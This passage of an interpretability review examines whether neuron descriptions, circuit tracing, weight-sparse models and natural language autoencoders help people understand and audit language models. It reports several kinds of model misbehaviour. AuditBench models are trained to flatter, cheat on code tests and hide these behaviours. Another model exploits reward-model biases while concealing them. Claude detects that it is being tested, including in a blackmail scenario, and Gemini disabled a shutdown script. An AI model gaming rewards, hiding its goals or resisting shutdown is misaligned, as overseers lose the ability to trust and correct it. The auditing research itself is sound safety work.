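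### How much depended on choosing by hand

The evidence for the Texas circuit came from attribution, neuron descriptions and steering. Attribution narrowed hundreds of thousands of neurons to 257 that seemed to matter for this answer, but didn't show what any of them did. The descriptions suggested roles for some of these neurons, and steering tested those roles. Without the descriptions, the team would have had 257 unlabelled neurons and no obvious groups to steer.

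The choice of 23 neurons weakens one of the paper's claims. Arora and colleagues call it striking that their six groups match the categories in Anthropic's study, even though the model and units differ. But they knew those categories when they read the descriptions, and they kept less than a tenth of the neurons. Any prompt about a state capital will probably activate some neurons with descriptions about states, capitals and Texas, whether or not the model reasons in two steps.

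The steering results are stronger evidence that the labels are right. If the two "Texas" neurons had been mislabelled, we would not expect suppressing them to produce the capitals of other states. The evidence would be even stronger if the team had fixed the multiplier in advance, because choosing it freely between −4 and 4 gives each group several chances to have an effect.

Steering also can't show whether the 23 neurons are enough. The case study doesn't run the faithfulness and completeness tests on them, and the other 234 neurons may include backups, neurons that suppress wrong answers, or a different route to "Austin". Someone who sees only the diagram of six groups could easily mistake it for the whole computation.

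### Descriptions that miss a neuron's role

In an appendix, the team looked at a larger agreement circuit of 500 nodes, for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have". Some of its neurons have descriptions that fit the task, such as one about third-person plural pronouns, but others do not. One neuron matters on the sentence's subject, and the description of its positive end begins "words indicating qualities or categories". The researchers read the exemplars for that end and concluded that it fires on plural nouns in several languages. Another neuron's negative end is described as being about references to objects or concepts, but its exemplars are mostly plural subjects.

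The researchers had an advantage over the explainer because they knew the neurons mattered for agreement and could look for grammatical number. An explainer given only exemplars is more likely to describe the subject matter of the text. Someone searching the published descriptions for "plural" would have found the first neuron only through the description of its negative end, which mentions a plural suffix.

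Addition gives an even clearer example. The team ran Llama on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that matter only when the answer ends in a particular digit. For each neuron, the team calculated the probability that its attribution score is higher on a random sum with that final digit than on a random sum without it. This probability would be about 0.5 for a neuron unrelated to the digit.

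One neuron scored 0.999 for sums ending in 1, though its description begins 'the conjunction "and" preceding lists'. Another scored 0.990 for sums ending in 7, and its description at least contains a clue, since it is about years such as 2017 and 1797. Choosing the best of many neurons can produce high scores by chance, so the team also looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. It found almost none apart from one for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5, which both make sense in base ten because 2 and 5 divide 10.

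These descriptions may be accurate about the neurons' strongest activations in ordinary text, where addition problems are rare. But they do little to explain addition, because the neurons' roles there involve a relation between two numbers that no single token shows. The researchers found these roles by systematically varying the prompt and looking at attribution scores, without using the descriptions.

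### Describing whole circuits automatically

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates most of what the Texas study did by hand. It traces circuits in the same way, then groups their neurons and describes each group. It uses an attribution profile instead of exemplars. The profile has two lists for each neuron and prompt. The first estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second estimates how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token.

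Exemplars mark the tokens on which a neuron fires, but the cause may be much earlier in the text. In a sample of 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. More distant tokens became increasingly important in later layers. For example, a neuron might fire on "is" because of a question about state capitals many words before. An exemplar with brackets around "is" would not show this, but an attribution profile could.

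ADAG puts two neurons in the same group if both lists are similar. It measures each similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two. If two neurons respond to the same tokens (0.9) but have mostly different effects (0.1), their overall similarity is only 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. This keeps neurons that promote an answer apart from neurons that suppress it. The researchers still choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the questions about capitals.

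Language models then write up to 20 descriptions of each group's inputs and 20 of its effects, and a simulator scores them. On eight groups that people had assembled for the Texas question, the best automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average, against 0.78 for a human expert's. The best automatic descriptions of effects averaged 0.81, against 0.65 for the expert's. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because each was the best of up to 20 attempts and because one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both wrote and simulated the descriptions of effects.

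When ADAG analysed the Dallas question, switching off most groups, one at a time, made little difference. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without a group labelled "capital city first token", its top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off a third group lowered "Austin" to 87.9%, and switching off any one of the other 22 left it above 94%.

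This partly answers the worry about hand selection, because an algorithm formed the groups, every group got the same intervention, and the groups that made little difference serve as a comparison. The labels also pointed to a mistake on a question whose answer is Atlanta. Llama tended to answer "Georgia", but "Atlanta" became the top answer when the team switched off a group labelled "state name bias".

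The labels are less stable than the effects. The paper's appendix has two lists of short labels for groups with the same numbers. Group 8 is "not[factual city answers]" in one and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the other. Both labels mean that the group suppresses certain answers, but a reader would expect different answers to be suppressed in each case.

The team's second case is closer to a safety audit. Researchers at Transluce had found a prompt in which a hurried user mentions five leftover pills, and Llama sometimes recommends taking all of them at once. Slight changes to the wording moved the rate of harmful answers anywhere between 0% and 88.5%. ADAG traced circuits for more than 150 versions and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The team then steered individual groups on the original prompt, which by its own measure led to harmful advice 28% of the time:

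| Label of the group | Harmful answers when switched off | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

ADAG found neurons that affect this behaviour. The "ridiculous" group responds to that word in the user's complaint, so the team also learned which part of the prompt caused much of the behaviour. Steering somewhat damaged the model's answers in general. With the "pills safety redirect" group switched off, 21% of them were incoherent, compared with 5% normally.

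Several labels would have misled an auditor, though. Switching off the "medication safety deflection" neurons eliminated harmful advice, and switching off the "unsafe pill advice framing" neurons doubled its rate, the opposite of what their labels suggest. Anyone who had amplified the "medication safety deflection" neurons to make Llama safer would, if anything, have made it less safe. The team thinks the "urgent medication reminders" group has little to do with medicine and helps Llama follow instructions in general.

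### Models trained to have small circuits

OpenAI has also tried changing the model to make its circuits easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections.

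The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and cut each model down to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model with the same overall prediction error. The nodes in a circuit can be neurons, single channels of an attention head, or entries that a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Fixing every node outside the circuit at its average activation preserved performance on the task, while disabling only the circuit badly damaged it.

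One task is to end a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quote, and a second is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the model's answer.

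Exemplars would probably lead to the descriptions "opening quotation marks" and "double quotation marks", which are correct but incomplete. They wouldn't explain why the model needs both neurons, and the second would omit that neuron's negative activations, without which the model couldn't close single-quoted strings.

A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head compares the average with a threshold to detect a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and we would expect the model to mistakenly close only one.

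Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the model did make it on long lists. They also made it close two brackets on a flat list by putting an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment. Longer lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect them ever to match leading systems. They interpreted only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some nodes didn't have a single meaning outside their task, and concepts in the harder tasks were still spread over several nodes.

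The team also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with extra layers called bridges that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quote. They suggest training such a sparse model only on text relevant to a particular concern, such as deception, instead of trying to explain a large model completely. So far they have tested the bridges only on very simple behaviours.

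### Are descriptions precise enough for circuits?

Arora and colleagues think automatic descriptions complement circuit tracing, because attribution finds the neurons and connections that matter and descriptions make them readable. In *ADAG*, they also argue that language models would be essential even if researchers had fully reverse-engineered a model, because someone would still have to put the result into words people understand.

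Gao and colleagues are more sceptical of readable summaries. They object that earlier methods get understandable circuits by "abstracting away complex computations that are only partially understood", so the circuit may partly reflect the researchers' choice of abstraction. They are criticising circuits built from learned features, but the objection applies at least as well to neuron descriptions, which leave out the computation.

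In the bracket circuit, one entry of the residual stream holds the average number of open brackets, and "list nesting depth" would be a natural description of it. That description would be accurate on short lists, but it would mislead a reader into expecting the model to handle long nested lists equally well. The prediction that the model fails on them came from knowing that its attention weights make it take an average.

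How precise a description needs to be depends on how it will be used. If researchers use descriptions to decide which neurons to steer, an experiment can correct a bad description, as it did with the medication groups. But when they want to predict how a model will behave in a situation they haven't tested, they have no experiment to correct errors, and a description that is only roughly right may be worse than none.

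Larger models may require both approaches together. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complicated behaviours would be enormous at their level of detail, and that automated descriptions may be necessary to make sense of them. They also suspect that a lack of good units to describe has held back automated interpretability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. That would extend descriptions from neurons to the connections between them, though only in models that few people would choose to use. Gao and colleagues also suggest that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description at any level.

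## Whether neuron descriptions help people understand a model's behaviour

Even an accurate description of a neuron is only worth having if someone can use it. One test is whether people who have the descriptions can predict what the model will do on new inputs, and another is whether they can find a flaw in the model that nobody has pointed out to them. They should also do better than people who only question the model, because questioning is easy and needs no access to activations. Most of the evidence comes from SAE features. No controlled study appears to have run any of these tests on descriptions of MLP neurons, so the best evidence about neurons is a demonstration by Transluce.

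### Searching and steering neurons by description

Transluce used its descriptions of Llama's neurons to build what it calls an observability interface. Steinhardt, one of Transluce's founders, calls it Monitor in his talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*. When a user asks Llama a question, Monitor shows the most active neurons, grouped by similar descriptions. Choi and colleagues explain that the descriptions also let people search and steer the model in ordinary language. For example, someone can type "dates" to find neurons whose descriptions mention dates, then strengthen or suppress them and see how the answer changes.

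Steinhardt reports using Monitor to study why language models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. One possible explanation involves the Bible, where verse 9:11 comes after 9:8. If neurons described as Bible-related are active on the question, a user can suppress them and ask again. If Llama then answers correctly, those neurons probably contributed to the mistake.

This doesn't prove that Llama was treating the numbers as verses. Choi and colleagues noticed that "bible" neurons also fired on unrelated text, so the same neurons might respond to any two numbers with a dot between them. The question also has only two likely answers, so almost any disturbance that makes the wrong one less likely could lead to the right one. A better test would also suppress equally active neurons with other descriptions, for comparison. It would include pairs such as 9.8 and 9.999, since no chapter of the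 Bible has 999 verses.

A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the organisation's founders, described a similar case in which Llama answered that there were no "r"s in "berry". The reader had been trying for some time to fix such counting errors with SAEs and finally managed it with Monitor. This anecdote is encouraging, but the reader already knew about the error, as did everyone who asked about 9.8 and 9.11. Researchers had also found the harmful advice about leftover pills before they traced its circuits. These cases show that descriptions can help people investigate mistakes they already know about, and sometimes correct them, but not that descriptions help people discover new ones.

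### Predicting what a model does on an edited prompt

When Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing the call randomNum(10, 2), it usually claimed that the function returned numbers from 2 to 9, but the real range was 2 to 11. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Would this change your answer?* that renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the mistake from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30, so the old names had probably caused it.

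The team built a prediction test from thousands of experiments like this one. An investigator model looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to prompts that mostly came from real users. It then edited the prompts and measured how often the behaviour occurred in new responses. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that an edit would change this rate by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the team used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15.

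Opus made its predictions both with and without descriptions of SAE features. When it had them, it could make up to five requests per prediction, each for up to 32 tokens, and it saw descriptions of the 15 most active features at each token. The team scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that Opus rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the descriptions lowered this score by 0.005, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Varying the number of requests and tokens made no real difference, and neither did replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The descriptions didn't help with a second subject model, Qwen3-8B, either.

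Opus used what it read, and sometimes found a helpful clue in a description. But it was misled, or failed to find what it needed, often enough to cancel the benefit. Karvonen and colleagues note that the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal relation between them. In the randomNum case, "parameter names" and "numerical ranges" might both be accurate descriptions of active features, but a reader couldn't learn from them that the names cause the mistake about the range.

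The best-supported use of neuron descriptions is choosing which neurons to steer, as researchers did with the "capital" neurons, but the test leaves this out. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering because it would come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. They also can't tell how much better any predictor could have done, since some outcomes may be unpredictable without an experiment. Still, neuron descriptions seem unlikely to do better than descriptions of SAE features on this test, since they are less accurate and also give no information about causes.

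Training on past behaviour worked much better. After the team trained Qwen3-8B on the results of earlier experiments, its predictions about its own behaviour scored within 0.03 of Opus's. A Llama model trained on the same results predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, so the improvement seems to have come from the examples of behaviour rather than any special access Qwen had to its own internals.

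### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

Researchers can test whether a tool helps find unknown flaws by hiding a flaw in a model and asking an auditor to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 14 behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. They trained each behaviour into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents about the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

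The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The team ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone. The SAE tool showed it descriptions of the features that were active on 50 general prompts, after filtering out tokens where the features had no common theme. This tool provided little benefit on any type of model. The best tool had a helper model write many different openings, which the subject model then continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with this tool, which didn't use activations.

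That advantage depends heavily on how the models got their hidden behaviours. Most of it came from models trained on invented documents. These models may reveal their behaviour when they produce similar text. SAE descriptions did worse than clever prompting on the easier models. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with the stronger method for preventing confession. AuditBench didn't include descriptions of neurons.

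SAE features did help in one of the paper's case studies, where a model had learned to criticise proposed laws on AI. The agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone. When given descriptions of features about AI governance and criticism of government, it asked the model about policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. The descriptions suggested a useful hypothesis here, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose the case because the tool worked, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model with each of two prompting tools.

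In another case, the agent didn't use a relevant description. The model cheated on programming tests, and the SAE tool found a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent didn't work out what this meant and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The description covered the kind of text on which the model cheated, but the agent still had to suspect cheating on its own.

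### Putting whole activations into words

Some newer methods describe everything a model represents at one token, without naming any neurons or features. Anthropic announced its natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026 as a more readable alternative to SAEs and attribution graphs, whose outputs still take work to interpret. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a "verbaliser" turns an activation vector $h$ into a few short paragraphs. A "reconstructor" turns the text back into a vector $\hat h$. With $\bar h$ as the average activation, the quality of the reconstruction is

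$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The team first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each token, which gave a value of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training with rewards for accurate reconstruction raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

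The team tested whether this training had produced a private code by paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and shuffling their points. Each change reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The explanations often contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and good reconstruction doesn't rule these out. For a passage on Korean history, for instance, the verbaliser named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it also appears in the explanations of nearby tokens. When the team deleted single claims, deleting true ones worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

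#### Are these explanations easier to check?

Auditors care most about claims about what a model is thinking, which are much harder to check than claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested but didn't mention it. They counted a response as showing this awareness if the explanation for any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. More than 5% of responses met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test. The rate fell or stayed the same when the team made the prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered Claude towards thinking it was in a test and fell when they steered it away.

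This is reasonable evidence that the explanations reflect something real, though the percentages don't show how strongly Claude suspected a test. In one evaluation, where Claude had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, open mentions of being tested were more common in Claude's own text than in the explanations, because the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed the short passages containing them.

Another check is to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the team changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and steered Claude by the difference between them. About half the time, Claude ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. This resembles steering a neuron to test its description, but the reconstructor adds another possible source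 of error.

A neuron description is easier to test on new text than an NLA explanation. "Fires on years" is a claim about every text, so researchers can test it on as many new sentences as they like. An NLA explanation concerns one activation at one token, and most of its claims can't be tested elsewhere. It also takes about 500 tokens to explain each token of text, so a 10,000-token transcript would need about 5 million, whereas a neuron's description needs to be written only once.

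#### Finding a hidden objective

NLAs did better than SAE features in an audit of a Claude model with a hidden objective. The model's training included invented documents about a fictional research paper, which listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent had to find out that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in the scoring.

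SAE features helped the agent notice particular habits, such as the chocolate, but didn't reliably lead it to the underlying cause. With NLAs, the agent could find the cause even without seeing the training data, because some explanations mentioned reward-model biases directly. But when it could search the documents used in the model's initial training, it did well without either tool, and adding NLAs didn't improve its results.

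In the test on edited prompts, by contrast, NLAs helped as little as SAE features did. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because special training that gives a model a behaviour can also leave an odd idea in its activations, such as reward-model bias during a conversation about omelettes. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already visible in the prompt, and the difficulty is knowing which part matters. A search of the NLA explanations for Gemma found explicit statements that the edited part caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that did cause it.

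Karvonen and colleagues also question how often NLAs give people ideas they wouldn't have had anyway. In one of Anthropic's examples, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. NLA explanations suggested that the model represented the user as Russian, which led the team to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour and three others to older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five possible explanations of each. For each behaviour, the first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts. Several researchers worked on both this paper and Anthropic's.

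### A cheap index and the problem of absence

Supporters of neuron descriptions can accept most of these limitations and still find the descriptions useful. An index of descriptions covers every neuron in the model, and anyone can search it in seconds without knowing in advance what to look for. A wrong description does little harm if the user treats it as a hypothesis and tests it by steering. The method should also improve as explainers do. *Introducing Transluce* compares a model to a vast cavern and proposes that teams of AI agents map it for a human explorer. It argues that this approach puts Transluce "on the right side of the bitter lesson", a reference to Richard Sutton's claim that methods which can use more computation eventually beat those built on human expertise.

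More computation helps only when descriptions are poorly written or tested too little. Even the best explainer can't learn from exemplars how a neuron affects the output. So the argument for more computation is stronger for systems that also run experiments on a neuron's effects than for the original method.

Critics worry most about what happens when a search finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and searches the index for neurons related to it. Suppose also that such a search finds suspicious neurons in 60% of models that have the behaviour and, by mistake, in 20% of those that don't. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the model has the behaviour becomes

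$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 0.05$$

The search has halved the auditor's estimate of the probability that the model has the behaviour, which is useful but not reassuring. To bring the estimate below 1%, the search would have to find suspicious neurons in about 93% of models with the behaviour. Nobody has published such a detection rate for neuron descriptions, and there are good reasons to expect a low one. A rare behaviour may not appear in any exemplar, its concept may be spread over many neurons, and the neurons involved may be described as responding to something else. A misleading description makes matters worse if the auditor stops looking because of it.

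Prompting, the critics' preferred alternative, also can't prove that a behaviour is absent, as the hardest models in AuditBench show. But so far it has usually found more flaws for less work, which makes it the better place to start. Descriptions would still be worth using alongside it if they found different flaws.

### From reverse engineering to a pragmatic approach

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once hoped for a nearly complete explanation of neural networks. According to his profile at the research training programme MATS, he has been more pessimistic about this since mid-2024. In 2025 he and his team explained their change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They now judge methods by "proxy tasks", practical tests on today's models that stand in for problems expected with more powerful ones. In the executive summary,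 they advise researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and add complexity only when these fail.

The team's experience with SAEs was one reason. It had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the error in SAE reconstructions, without knowing how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more from testing SAEs on practical tasks. Classifiers built from SAE features mostly didn't work better on unfamiliar data, although the team had predicted they would, and using SAEs to make models forget things also gave poor results. The team still considers SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, but it recommends that researchers who already have a clear question build a dataset to study it directly. An index of neuron descriptions would presumably have the same strengths and weaknesses.

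Two cases illustrate the preference for simple methods. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% in Anthropic's tests, partly because the model could often tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a single direction associated with this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this steering. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Nanda's team read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

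Nanda still supports looking inside models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls himself a "big convert to probes", simple classifiers that detect a chosen property in a model's activations, and recommends a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. But in the interviewer Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Unlike an index of descriptions, a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so it can't point an auditor to an unexpected concern. Its error rate on those examples is measurable, however, so the auditor can take it into account.

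### The case for keeping the larger ambition

Others think this approach gives up too much. One reader of the DeepMind post replied that major discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Testing on today's models may also favour methods that work only on those models. The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers measure both understanding and performance, they end up prioritising performance. It uses NLAs as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the verbaliser may invent the thoughts an auditor wants to monitor.

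In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei writes that nobody can stop AI's progress but that people can still influence the order in which things are built. If people need a reliable way of understanding models before the most powerful ones arrive, slow research on it has to start early, even if it has no immediate use. A detailed account of a model's mechanisms could also do more than a partial one to rule out a dangerous behaviour. Neither a probe nor an index of descriptions can rule one out.

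Nanda's team agrees that part of the field should continue with basic research, but says its members disagree about how much. The team thinks too many researchers already choose such work because they enjoy it, and suggests they check after about two weeks whether a line of research is making progress. It doesn't rule out that complete reverse engineering might succeed with more time.

Neuron descriptions are not especially well suited to either pragmatic interpretability work or the search for a full explanation of a model. In pragmatic work, they need to help with a task that prompting and probes can't already do as easily. For researchers who want a full explanation, a list of labels is at most a guide to which neurons to study.
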